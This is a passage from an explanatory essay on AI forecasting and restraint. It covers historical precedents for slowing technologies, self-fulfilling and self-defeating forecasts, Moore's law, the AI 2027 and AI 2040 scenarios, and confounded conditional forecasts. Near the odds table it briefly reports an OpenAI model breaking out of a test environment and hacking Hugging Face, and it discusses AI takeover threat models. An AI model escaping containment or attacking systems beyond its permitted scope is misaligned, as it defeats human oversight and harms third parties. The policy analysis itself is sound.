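| | Size of the prize | Number of actors | Visibility of cheating | Available substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Very large for a threatened state | Dozens of states could try | High for tests, moderate for secret plants | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally |
| **CFCs** | Moderate | Few large producers, users everywhere | High, because the gases show up in the air | Good replacements within years |
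| **Biological weapons** | Small for most armies | Many states with laboratories | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| **Heritable gene editing** | Small so far, with long delays | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until somebody announces a birth | Embryo screening in most cases |
| **Frontier AI** | Very large, with quick returns | Few developers now, more later | Moderate for large data centres, low for research | Narrower or less capable AI, for some purposes |

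Katja Grace, who ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people in AI are too pessimistic about restraining technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Commercial pressure can also be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that "people make real choices about technology", and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most of us assume.

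Grace also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country must sign. Even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful rarely wear them in the street, because it would look strange. Similar social pressure keeps most scientists from genetically editing babies.

Sceptics can reasonably object that many of these examples are too easy. No government feared that a rival's strep vaccine would leave it defenceless. The delay to penicillin looks more like neglect than choice, and nobody is neglecting AI. A fair comparison must therefore account for how AI differs from the historical cases.

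**The prize** is where AI looks least like the successes. A country that starts a nuclear weapons programme gets no bomb for years, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they go, which gives them money and a reason to continue. Grace replies that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers is no prize, so no deep economic force pushes people to build it. That is true, but a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will still see an enormous prize.

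Delaying AI can be worthwhile even if its benefits would be huge. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that about 0.75% of people die each year. If safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, a year's delay would give each person a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrived. But the delay would still be worthwhile if that year of safety research lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by a full percentage point. Carlsmith thinks gains of this size are quite achievable for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

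**The number of actors** favours restraint at present, because only a handful of developers are at the frontier, but any one of them could continue alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The nuclear treaty also faced the problem of newcomers, but one uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger everybody, whereas a country with one bomb does not automatically do so.

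Cheating would be easier to spot in some parts of AI than in others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments locate the chips and monitor their use. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest in 2025, and require permission for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nuclear weapons inspectors can similarly look for uranium and the plants that enrich it.

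Research on algorithms is more like biological weapons research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after four years a permitted training run could match one that would have needed 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues would also ban the most dangerous research, and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

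Substitutes are the most uncertain part of the comparison. Refrigerators worked almost as well without CFCs. Some people hope narrow AI tools could similarly provide most of the benefits of AGI, in medicine for example, without the same danger. Carlsmith thinks relying on narrow tools would mean giving up more than their advocates expect. A tool that helps a chemist is not a full substitute for a system that can do the chemist's whole job, which a company or army may want.

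The precedents therefore support slowing AI or limiting who has the most dangerous systems more than a permanent worldwide ban. Governments came closest to eliminating a technology when its users had good substitutes, as with CFCs. When a technology promised large advantages, as nuclear weapons did, governments restricted its spread, but the leading powers kept building it. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they may not be typical. Historians have written far more about weapons that countries built than about those they cancelled, so restraint may be more common than it looks.

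Restraint may also become politically possible suddenly. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their treaty, and Carlsmith regards political will as the main obstacle to any serious restraint. Governments did little together about CFCs for a decade after Molina and Rowland's warning, then agreed on binding cuts within about two years of learning of the damage over Antarctica. Acting that late worked because the ozone layer could still recover. Anyone who waits for equally clear evidence about superintelligence is assuming that people will survive the first disaster.

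## Can a forecast change what it predicts?

Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs helped bring about the treaty that protected the ozone layer. A forecast of the ozone level in 2020 that extended the trend in CFC use would have been badly wrong, because people responded to the danger. A forecast is reflexive if people's reactions to it change the outcome it describes. Those reactions can make the forecast fail, as with ozone, or make it come true.

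### Bank runs and traffic jams

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be unable to pay its depositors. Some of them rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so anyone who sees the queue has a good reason to join it, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this could happen only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

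Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to expose because the outcome seems to confirm them. Someone who starts a rumour that causes a bank to fail can point to the closed bank as proof. One way to test for them is to see what happens when people stop acting on the belief. White American trade unionists used to exclude black workers, saying that black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that many black workers took strikebreaking jobs because unions had shut them out of other work. Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black workers.

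Merton also mentioned the opposite, a self-defeating forecast, which he called a "suicidal prophecy". If the radio forecasts a jam on the motorway, drivers may take other roads and leave the motorway clear. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) calls people "hermits" if, like these drivers, they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers" if, like depositors in a bank run, they do the same.

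### Can anyone publish a correct forecast?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. If people react to a forecast, the forecaster can publish a corrected one, but people will then react to the correction, and so on forever.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecast can, in principle, still be correct after everyone has read it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year in a paper on election polls. They assumed that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the published forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Under that assumption, at least one such forecast exists.

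The argument is easiest to see for a single probability. Let *p* be the published probability of an event, and *r*(*p*) its probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is consistent if *r*(*p*) = *p*. On a graph with *p* along the bottom and *r* up the side, both running from 0 to 1, this happens wherever the curve for *r* meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and end on or below it, because no probability is above 1. A curve without gaps cannot get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this idea to many quantities at once.

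Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security agency publishes the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals next year. The higher the figure, the more hospitals improve their defences:

*r* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

| Published chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

We find the consistent forecast by setting *r* equal to *p*. Then *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, which means a forecast of 50% is the only one that comes true.

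In this example, the agency could also reach the consistent forecast by repeatedly correcting itself. If it started at 80%, its next forecasts would be 32%, about 61%, 44% and 54%, each closer to 50% than the one before. But Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, warned against confusing this process with their theorem. A consistent forecast can exist even if the corrections never converge. If *r* = 1 − *p*, for instance, an agency that starts at 80% will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, even though 50% is consistent.

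The accurate forecast may not do the most good. If the agency published a forecast of 100%, the chance of an attack would fall to 20%, compared with 50% under the accurate forecast. But hospitals would probably stop believing an agency that kept announcing attacks that didn't happen, and the formula would then no longer describe how they react.

To calculate a consistent forecast, the forecaster must know how people will react to it, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast could therefore exist without anybody ever finding it. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a critique of Simon's paper, goes further, arguing that the theorem is misplaced here because the proof really depends on claims about society. This is a fair warning against treating the result as a discovery about how people behave, since the mathematics guarantees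 a consistent forecast only if people react as it assumes. The mathematics also has limits of its own. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

Governments can easily break the assumption of continuity. Suppose a law requires emergency measures whenever the official forecast puts the chance of an attack at 50% or more, and these measures cut the real chance from 80% to 20%. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

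Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing the forecast at random. If the agency tossed a coin each year and published either 50% or a figure just below it, attacks would happen in about half of all years, as forecast. Perdomo also proved that such a method can be learned efficiently from data. Randomizing helps when a hospital or school makes thousands of similar forecasts, but it is little use for forecasting the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

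### When more than one forecast can come true

Hospitals that heed a warning push the outcome away from the forecast. When people follow a forecast instead, several different forecasts can be consistent.

Suppose a company designs a new kind of AI chip. Other companies will write software for it only if they expect it to become the industry standard, and it will become the standard only if they write the software. A respected forecaster publishes an estimate of the chance that it will. If the forecast is 30% or lower, hardly any companies write software for the chip, and the real chance is 10%. As the forecast rises from 30% to 70%, the real chance rises in a straight line from 10% to 90%. Above 70%, the real chance stays at 90%.

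On the rising part, *r* goes up by 0.8 while *p* goes up by 0.4, so *r* rises twice as fast as *p*:

*r* = 0.1 + 2 × (*p* − 0.3) = 2*p* − 0.5

Setting *r* equal to *p* gives 0.5. The flat parts give two more solutions, 0.1 and 0.9, so the forecaster can publish 10%, 50% or 90% and be right.

The forecast of 50% is unstable because each correction doubles any small error. A forecaster who published 52% and kept correcting it would move to 54%, 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 90%. One who started at 48% would end at 10%.

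Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both stable and truthful, and the forecaster cannot decide which to publish by studying the chip more closely. Yet the chip is nine times as likely to succeed after a forecast of 90% as after one of 10%. The forecaster is therefore partly choosing the outcome, though no forecast can raise the chance of success above 90% or cut it below 10%.

A record of accuracy would not reveal a forecaster who abused this power. Suppose the forecaster owns shares in the chip company and publishes 90% for that reason. The expected Brier score, the measure used earlier for the AI Digest survey, is

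0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The forecast of 10% has the same expected score. Readers would need to know about the shares, and preferably hear from other forecasters who don't own any.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely.

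When such a model becomes less accurate, developers usually retrain it on newer data. But the newer data partly reflect decisions people made because of the old model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it helped to create would produce the same model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain technical conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on people's behaviour. Similarly, the agency's corrected forecast settles at 50% because each change in the forecast moves the chance of an attack by only 60% as much.

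A stable model can still be inaccurate. Perdomo describes an event whose real chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure will be right on average, but the forecasts will be no more informative than a coin toss. A forecaster who always publishes 0% will be off by one point, because the event will then happen 1% of the time. By steering the outcome, this second forecaster gets an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the one who is right on average.

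Rewarding a forecaster or a computer program purely for accuracy therefore also rewards it for making people more predictable. Real performative predictions are rarely this extreme, but according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), many make the predicted outcome more likely.

### Moore's law

The most famous forecast in computing became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

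The revised forecast did remarkably well. Intel, a company Moore had co-founded, put about 2,300 transistors on its first microprocessor in 1971. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years gives

2,300 × 2<sup>25</sup> ≈ 77 billion.

Apple's M1 Max chip, released in 2021, had 57 billion.

The forecast succeeded partly because the industry organised itself around it. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and how companies, investors and governments planned their research around those roadmaps. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design software from many companies, all ready at about the same time. Each supplier can use Moore's law to set its own deadlines if it expects the others to keep to the same schedule. Moore said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less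 a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that progressed more slowly than the law predicted would fall behind.

The trend behind Moore's law was real before anybody planned around it, so the law was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense. But companies had to work harder and harder to keep the trend going. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. It is hard to judge how much the forecast itself contributed to this effort, because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, and companies would have paid for much of the research anyway.

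Belief in Moore's forecast could not overcome physics. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its doublings were taking closer to two and a half years. If Moore had predicted a doubling every month, shared belief in the forecast would not have made it happen.

### Have forecasts changed the course of AI?

Axios' *First look*, published in July 2026, reports that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, which also "created waves" among AI researchers and the media. Few forecasts reach anyone so senior. But a politician can read a forecast without acting on it, and Axios does not link any of Vance's decisions to *AI 2027*.

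There is somewhat better evidence that a warning affected the United Nations. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini recount, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards the global governance of AI and presented them as a response, saying, "We must take those warnings seriously." He was speaking at the launch of a policy paper on online information, so the UN was already working on related problems, but the warning clearly affected how he justified his proposals.

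The founding of OpenAI is a clear case of a belief about AI's future affecting what people built. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December, and the email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman was writing to a potential backer and may not have given all his motives, but he did use the inevitability of AI as a reason to enter the competition, years before ChatGPT made AI a large consumer business.

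Fisher and Severini generalize this reasoning. A company that believes AGI is coming whatever it does will see little point in holding back, since a rival would get there first. The more companies and governments believe this, the more of them join the race, and the sooner AGI is likely to arrive. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is.

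This resembles the chip example, where the forecast of success is right only because people believe it. It is a plausible account of how some founders think, but nobody has measured how much such beliefs have sped up AI. Companies also compete for ordinary profits, so one that thought AGI was a fantasy might still build better models to sell to programmers.

Forecasts about a rival can also help to bring about what they predict. Merton described how two nations that think war is inevitable may each build up arms in "defence" until the build-up helps to cause the war. A similar build-up, though no war, followed when American intelligence analysts forecast in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961 they estimated that it had no more than 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970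 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 long-range missiles of its own. The Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so the American build-up was probably only part of the cause.

Forecasts of a Chinese or American lead in AI could have the same effect, but the evidence so far is mostly about language. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories reinforce themselves, because governments want returns on what they have invested and feel they must keep their promises. The documents are good evidence of how governments justified their spending, but not of whether they would have spent less if they had described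 AI as optional.

The effect on private investment is just as uncertain. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. This is probably true to some extent, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. That would be difficult, because a striking new model can lead forecasters to bring their dates forward and investors to spend more in the same week. Investment also influences forecasts, since forecasters treat it as evidence.

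Experiments can separate these causes. In 2020 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported that people playing an election game were less willing to pay to vote when a forecast made one side a strong favourite. Researchers could randomly assign different AGI forecasts to investors or officials and compare their decisions.

It is unclear even whether *AI 2027* will slow AI development or speed it up. It was written partly as a warning. In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed it with a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios quotes Kokotajlo as saying that a delay would give society more time to prepare. But an official could read *AI 2027*, in which a Chinese rival is only months behind, and conclude that the United States must hurry.

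If governments did slow down, many of the story's dates would turn out wrong, and its writers would be delighted. If superintelligence has still not arrived by 2035, anyone grading the forecast will have to work out whether the writers misjudged the technology or helped persuade people to delay it.

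## Should forecasts give probabilities for political decisions?

A forecaster could make a forecast easier to grade by estimating separately how fast AI can advance and how likely people are to slow it down. But the second estimate is a probability for a political decision, and experts have argued for decades about whether anyone should publish such probabilities. The best-known argument was among climate scientists.

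### The climate panel's missing probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They differed in population, economic growth and technology, and none included new climate policies. The panel sorted them into four families but refused to say how likely any scenario was. In 2001 it fed the scenarios into climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

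In *Nature* that May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people who had to act on the projections needed to know whether 5.8°C was likely or remote. If the experts wouldn't tell them, they would make up their own probabilities, probably badly. Equal weighting, the obvious method, gives different probabilities depending on whether it is applied to scenarios or to families of scenarios. The family with the fastest economic growth contained 17 of the 40 scenarios, so it gets a 42.5% chance if every scenario counts equally and 25% if every family does. Two months later the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper weighted the scenarios equally and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

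Schneider's argument is strong for anyone who has to spend money. Suppose a port authority can pay $10 million for a higher sea wall, which would prevent $100 million of damage if emissions are high and do nothing otherwise. The wall is worth building if the chance of high emissions is above 10%. An authority that declines to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to build the wall, and so acts as if the chance were above or below 10%.

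Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in July. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and what people do in 2050 will depend on what they chose in 2030. They feared that people would mistake experts' opinions for measurements.

That argument would rule out too much. People give useful probabilities for elections, which also happen only once, and we can check whether events to which a forecaster gave 70% happen about 70% of the time. A better argument for Grübler and Nakicenovic's position is that the panel was also writing for the governments whose policies would determine emissions. A port authority can treat global emissions like the weather because it has almost no influence on them, but a large government that does the same is treating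 its own policy as something it can't control.

### "Business as usual"

People still supplied probabilities when the scenarios left them out. In 2011 researchers published RCP8.5, the highest of four new emission pathways for the panel's next assessment. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and led to almost 5°C of warming by 2100. Its designers had called it "business as usual", and many scientists and journalists did too.

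In January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked people to stop presenting the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and they thought warming of around 3°C was more likely under existing policies. They also worried that an exaggerated baseline would make the problem look hopeless. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year because its total emissions for 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of actual emissions. That is a fair reason to use it for the next few decades, but it could still require an implausible amount of coal in 2090. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged such high emissions unlikely because of recent changes in the energy sector.

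"Business as usual" can mean what will happen if governments do nothing new, which is a conditional forecast, or what will probably happen. Much of the quarrel came from people switching between these meanings. RCP8.5 became less likely partly because governments had acted, for example by subsidising solar power until it could compete with coal. Its designers could hardly have included such subsidies in a scenario without climate policy.

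### Can you predict your own decision?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about individuals. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that people cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while deciding between them, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments concerns betting. Philosophers often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the price they would pay for a bet on it. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to go to a party. She would slightly prefer to stay at home, and she says there is a 30% chance she will go. A friend offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she goes. At 30%, the ticket is worth $3, so she should refuse to pay $4. But Ana can buy the ticket, go to the party and make a certain $6 profit. Whether she does so depends on how much she dislikes parties, so the price she will pay doesn't reveal how likely she thought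 she was to go.

Levi also argued that people cannot regard something as an option if they are certain they won't do it. If Ana is sure she will choose rationally and knows which choice is rational, she is certain of what she will do and has nothing left to decide.

James Joyce disagrees, as does Alan Hájek in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. They think the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief, because the bet gives Ana a new reason to go. Joyce adds that people who are deciding can set aside the evidence about what they will probably do, since their decision will settle the matter. It would also be strange if on Monday Ana could have a probability for going to the party, lose it on Tuesday while she thought about whether to go, and get it back on Wednesday.

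Joyce and Hájek are probably right that people can assign probabilities to their own choices, but Levi and Spohn were right to be suspicious of how people use them. If a smoker thinks there is a 90% chance that they will smoke tonight, that isn't a reason to smoke, but it is useful for other decisions, such as whether to meet friends in a bar where everybody smokes.

### When the decision belongs to a government

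Many people make a government's decisions, and each of them can use forecasts of what the others will do. A US president considering a treaty on AI needs to know how likely the Senate is to approve it, how likely China is to keep it and how likely the next president is to withdraw, but she has no use for the probability that she will propose it. A senator can leave his own vote out of the forecast but has to predict the other 99. An investor in Singapore, who has no part in these decisions, can reasonably want a single probability that the treaty will be proposed, approved and kept.

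Forecasters should give probabilities for political decisions. Readers who will take part in a decision need to know what would follow from each option, and other readers also need to know how likely each option is.

Members of the public are in the most awkward position because together they may control a decision that hardly any of them can affect alone. Suppose 60 senators privately support a law, but each expects it to fail and so says nothing. A forecaster who gives the law a 5% chance may be accurate, but the chance is low mainly because the senators stay silent. Senator Blumenthal made this kind of forecast when he said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen. A forecaster can help by publishing how many legislators would support the law if they thought it could pass.

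### Forecasting the fastest path

The AI Futures Project had left it unclear whether its forecast dates included guesses about politics. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for political delays, but its forecasters had not thought much about such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August 2026 they adopted the rule that all their dates describe what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

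This makes the forecasts more useful to legislators, who can compare the fastest path with the path under a law they are considering. Previously, a legislator might have relaxed after seeing a later date, without realising that it was later because the forecaster expected legislators to act.

The rule also has drawbacks. If governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly, because their condition won't have been met. "Technically feasible" isn't purely technical either, since the project's model still depends on how much companies choose to spend on chips. And readers can easily forget the condition, as they did with RCP8.5. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028. The senators needed to know whether that figure already included the chance that the Senate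 would act.

### *AI 2040*: a recommendation with odds attached

The project published its proposal for a slowdown between the United States and China in July 2026 as another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement. Without the slowdown, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story. The agreement has four principles:

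- **Buy time.** Developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that their systems are safe.
- **Research transparency.** Almost all AI research is public, while customers' use of AI stays private.
- **Broad diffusion.** Many companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, so that no company or government has a monopoly.
- **Reversibility.** If the agreement collapses, the parties can destroy the data centres built under it, so that they do not restart the race with far more compute.

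The writers had to decide whose behaviour to prescribe and whose to predict. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. This is close to what Levi and Spohn recommend. The American government is the intended reader, so the story contains no guess about whether it will choose well. China's agreement has to be believable, and the writers argue that China would want a deal because it is losing the race. If they had been writing for Beijing, they would have prescribed China's choices and predicted America's.

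Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many plans turn out to be unworkable when somebody writes out in detail how they would unfold. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny", and his example of planners ignoring it is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans could not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they won. Planners can expect their own side to follow the plan, but it is dangerous to expect the same of the enemy.

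*AI 2040* does not always make clear which of its parts are prescriptions. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports a criticism by Richard Ngo, who helped to review drafts, that readers struggle to tell what the writers are aiming for from what they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, answered by pointing to a supplement that labels the parts. But the plan also depends on people whom the writers are not advising. It has China build data centres in Canada, where the United States could easily seize them if the agreement broke down, and one critic could not imagine Canadian voters accepting this. The Canadians' consent ought to be a prediction, and it looks like an optimistic one.

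Political predictions can also change the advice. In the story, little of importance happens until the United States and China make their deal. Kokotajlo now thinks strict American rules should probably come first, because Congress could pass them more easily and China would be more willing to match rules that already existed.

The writers eventually put odds on the decision. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, gives a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) takes a slightly lower range from one of the project's supplements, which also covers the alternatives. The last column below shows estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, of what would happen if the United States tried each plan from early 2029. A takeover here means that AI systems with goals their makers did not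 intend seize control.

| Plan | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if tried |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| **B:** sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 8–15% | 50% (with physical attacks) |
| **C+:** slow down through American regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| **C:** the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
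| **D:** race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five authors thought Plan D the most likely, although it has the worst odds in the table. Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, but he is not confident in the exact figures.

A president choosing between the plans needs the last column and should ignore the part of the middle column that depends on her own choice. A European government working out what to prepare for needs both columns. The probabilities in the middle column also change with events. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut the one for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He had learned something about how frightened governments were likely to become, and he revised his forecast as he might after learning something about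 chips.

A plan can be worth recommending even if it will probably not happen. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the best course "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Doctors do this when they tell a patient to stop smoking. Somebody deciding whether to campaign for Plan A needs to know how much the campaign would change the odds. On Lifland's figures, Plan A is 72 − 25 = 47 percentage points more likely than Plan D to avoid a takeover. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.47 points, whether Plan A starts at 3% or 15%.

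### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. They also advise governments to use forecasts mainly to choose which futures to prepare for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach helps a government decide what to plan for, but one that has to divide a budget between ten such dangers faces the same problem as the port authority.

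Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can be an answer to the wrong question. In an invented example, AI is dangerous in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds and fairly safe in the other 500. Governments see some of the warning signs, so they adopt a slowdown in 80% of the dangerous worlds and only 20% of the safe ones. The slowdown halves the risk of a major accident in both kinds of world, from 40% to 20% in the dangerous ones and from 2% to 1% in the safe ones.

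| | Worlds with a slowdown | Accidents | Worlds without one | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 400 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| **Safe** | 100 | 1 | 400 | 8 |
| **Total** | 500 | 81 | 500 | 48 |

Accidents follow 81 of the 500 slowdowns (16.2%) and 48 of the 500 decisions not to slow down (9.6%). A forecaster who knew all this except which world we are in would correctly give those figures as the chances of an accident with and without a slowdown. A minister who read them as the effects of the policy would vote against a slowdown that halves the danger. Accidents are more common after slowdowns because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is more dangerous.

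The minister needs to know what would happen if governments adopted the slowdown regardless of the danger. With a slowdown in all 1,000 worlds, the risk is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%,

and with no slowdown anywhere it is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%.

Statisticians call the danger a confounder, because it affects both whether governments act and whether accidents happen.

### Removing the confounding

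The most direct remedy is to ask about dangerous and safe worlds separately. The forecaster then reports 20% against 40% for dangerous worlds and 1% against 2% for safe ones, and the benefit is obvious. Averaging 20% with 1%, and 40% with 2%, weighted by how common each kind of world is, gives the correct 10.5% and 21%.

But nobody can directly observe whether our world is dangerous or safe. Suppose a safety test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous worlds and 90% of safe ones, and governments' decisions depend on the real danger as before. When the test indicates danger, accidents follow 19.5% of slowdowns and 28.3% of decisions not to slow down, so slowing down looks helpful. When the test indicates safety, the figures are 6.8% and 3.0%, so slowing down still looks harmful. The averages across the two test results are 13.2% and 15.7%. They correctly show that slowing down helps, but they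 leave out most of the benefit because governments' decisions still reflect information about the danger that the test doesn't capture.

Forecasters can close that gap if they see everything the government sees, including secret intelligence, and make their forecasts just before it decides. They then learn nothing new about the danger from the decision. Most governments wouldn't share that much with outsiders, but they could employ forecasters who already have access.

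A lottery would work even without this information. If governments chose by tossing a coin, slowdowns would be equally common in dangerous and safe worlds, and the conditional forecasts would be 10.5% and 21%. No government will decide on a treaty with China this way, but it could use a lottery for smaller decisions, such as which data centres to inspect first when it has too few inspectors to visit them all. Close votes can serve a similar purpose. If a law passes or fails because one legislator is ill, the result is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

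Forecasters can also be asked what would happen if a law passed by luck, with everything else about the world unchanged. That is the right question for a minister, but good answers are hard to reward because the law will either pass or fail, and only one of those outcomes will ever occur.

Lifland's estimates for Plan A could be confounded in the opposite direction. Governments that negotiate and enforce a slowdown are probably unusually competent, and might handle AI better than most under any plan. If he was picturing such governments when he estimated 72%, persuading a less capable government to try Plan A would help less than the table suggests. He could check by estimating the results of Plan A and Plan D for the same president, Congress and leaders in Beijing.

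## Must the United States and China race?

Plan A, the slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends, works only if the United States and China both hold back. Many people doubt that they would, because it seems foolish for either country to wait while the other goes ahead. Whether waiting is foolish depends on what a country would gain by winning alone and how much the two trust each other.

### When racing is the best reply

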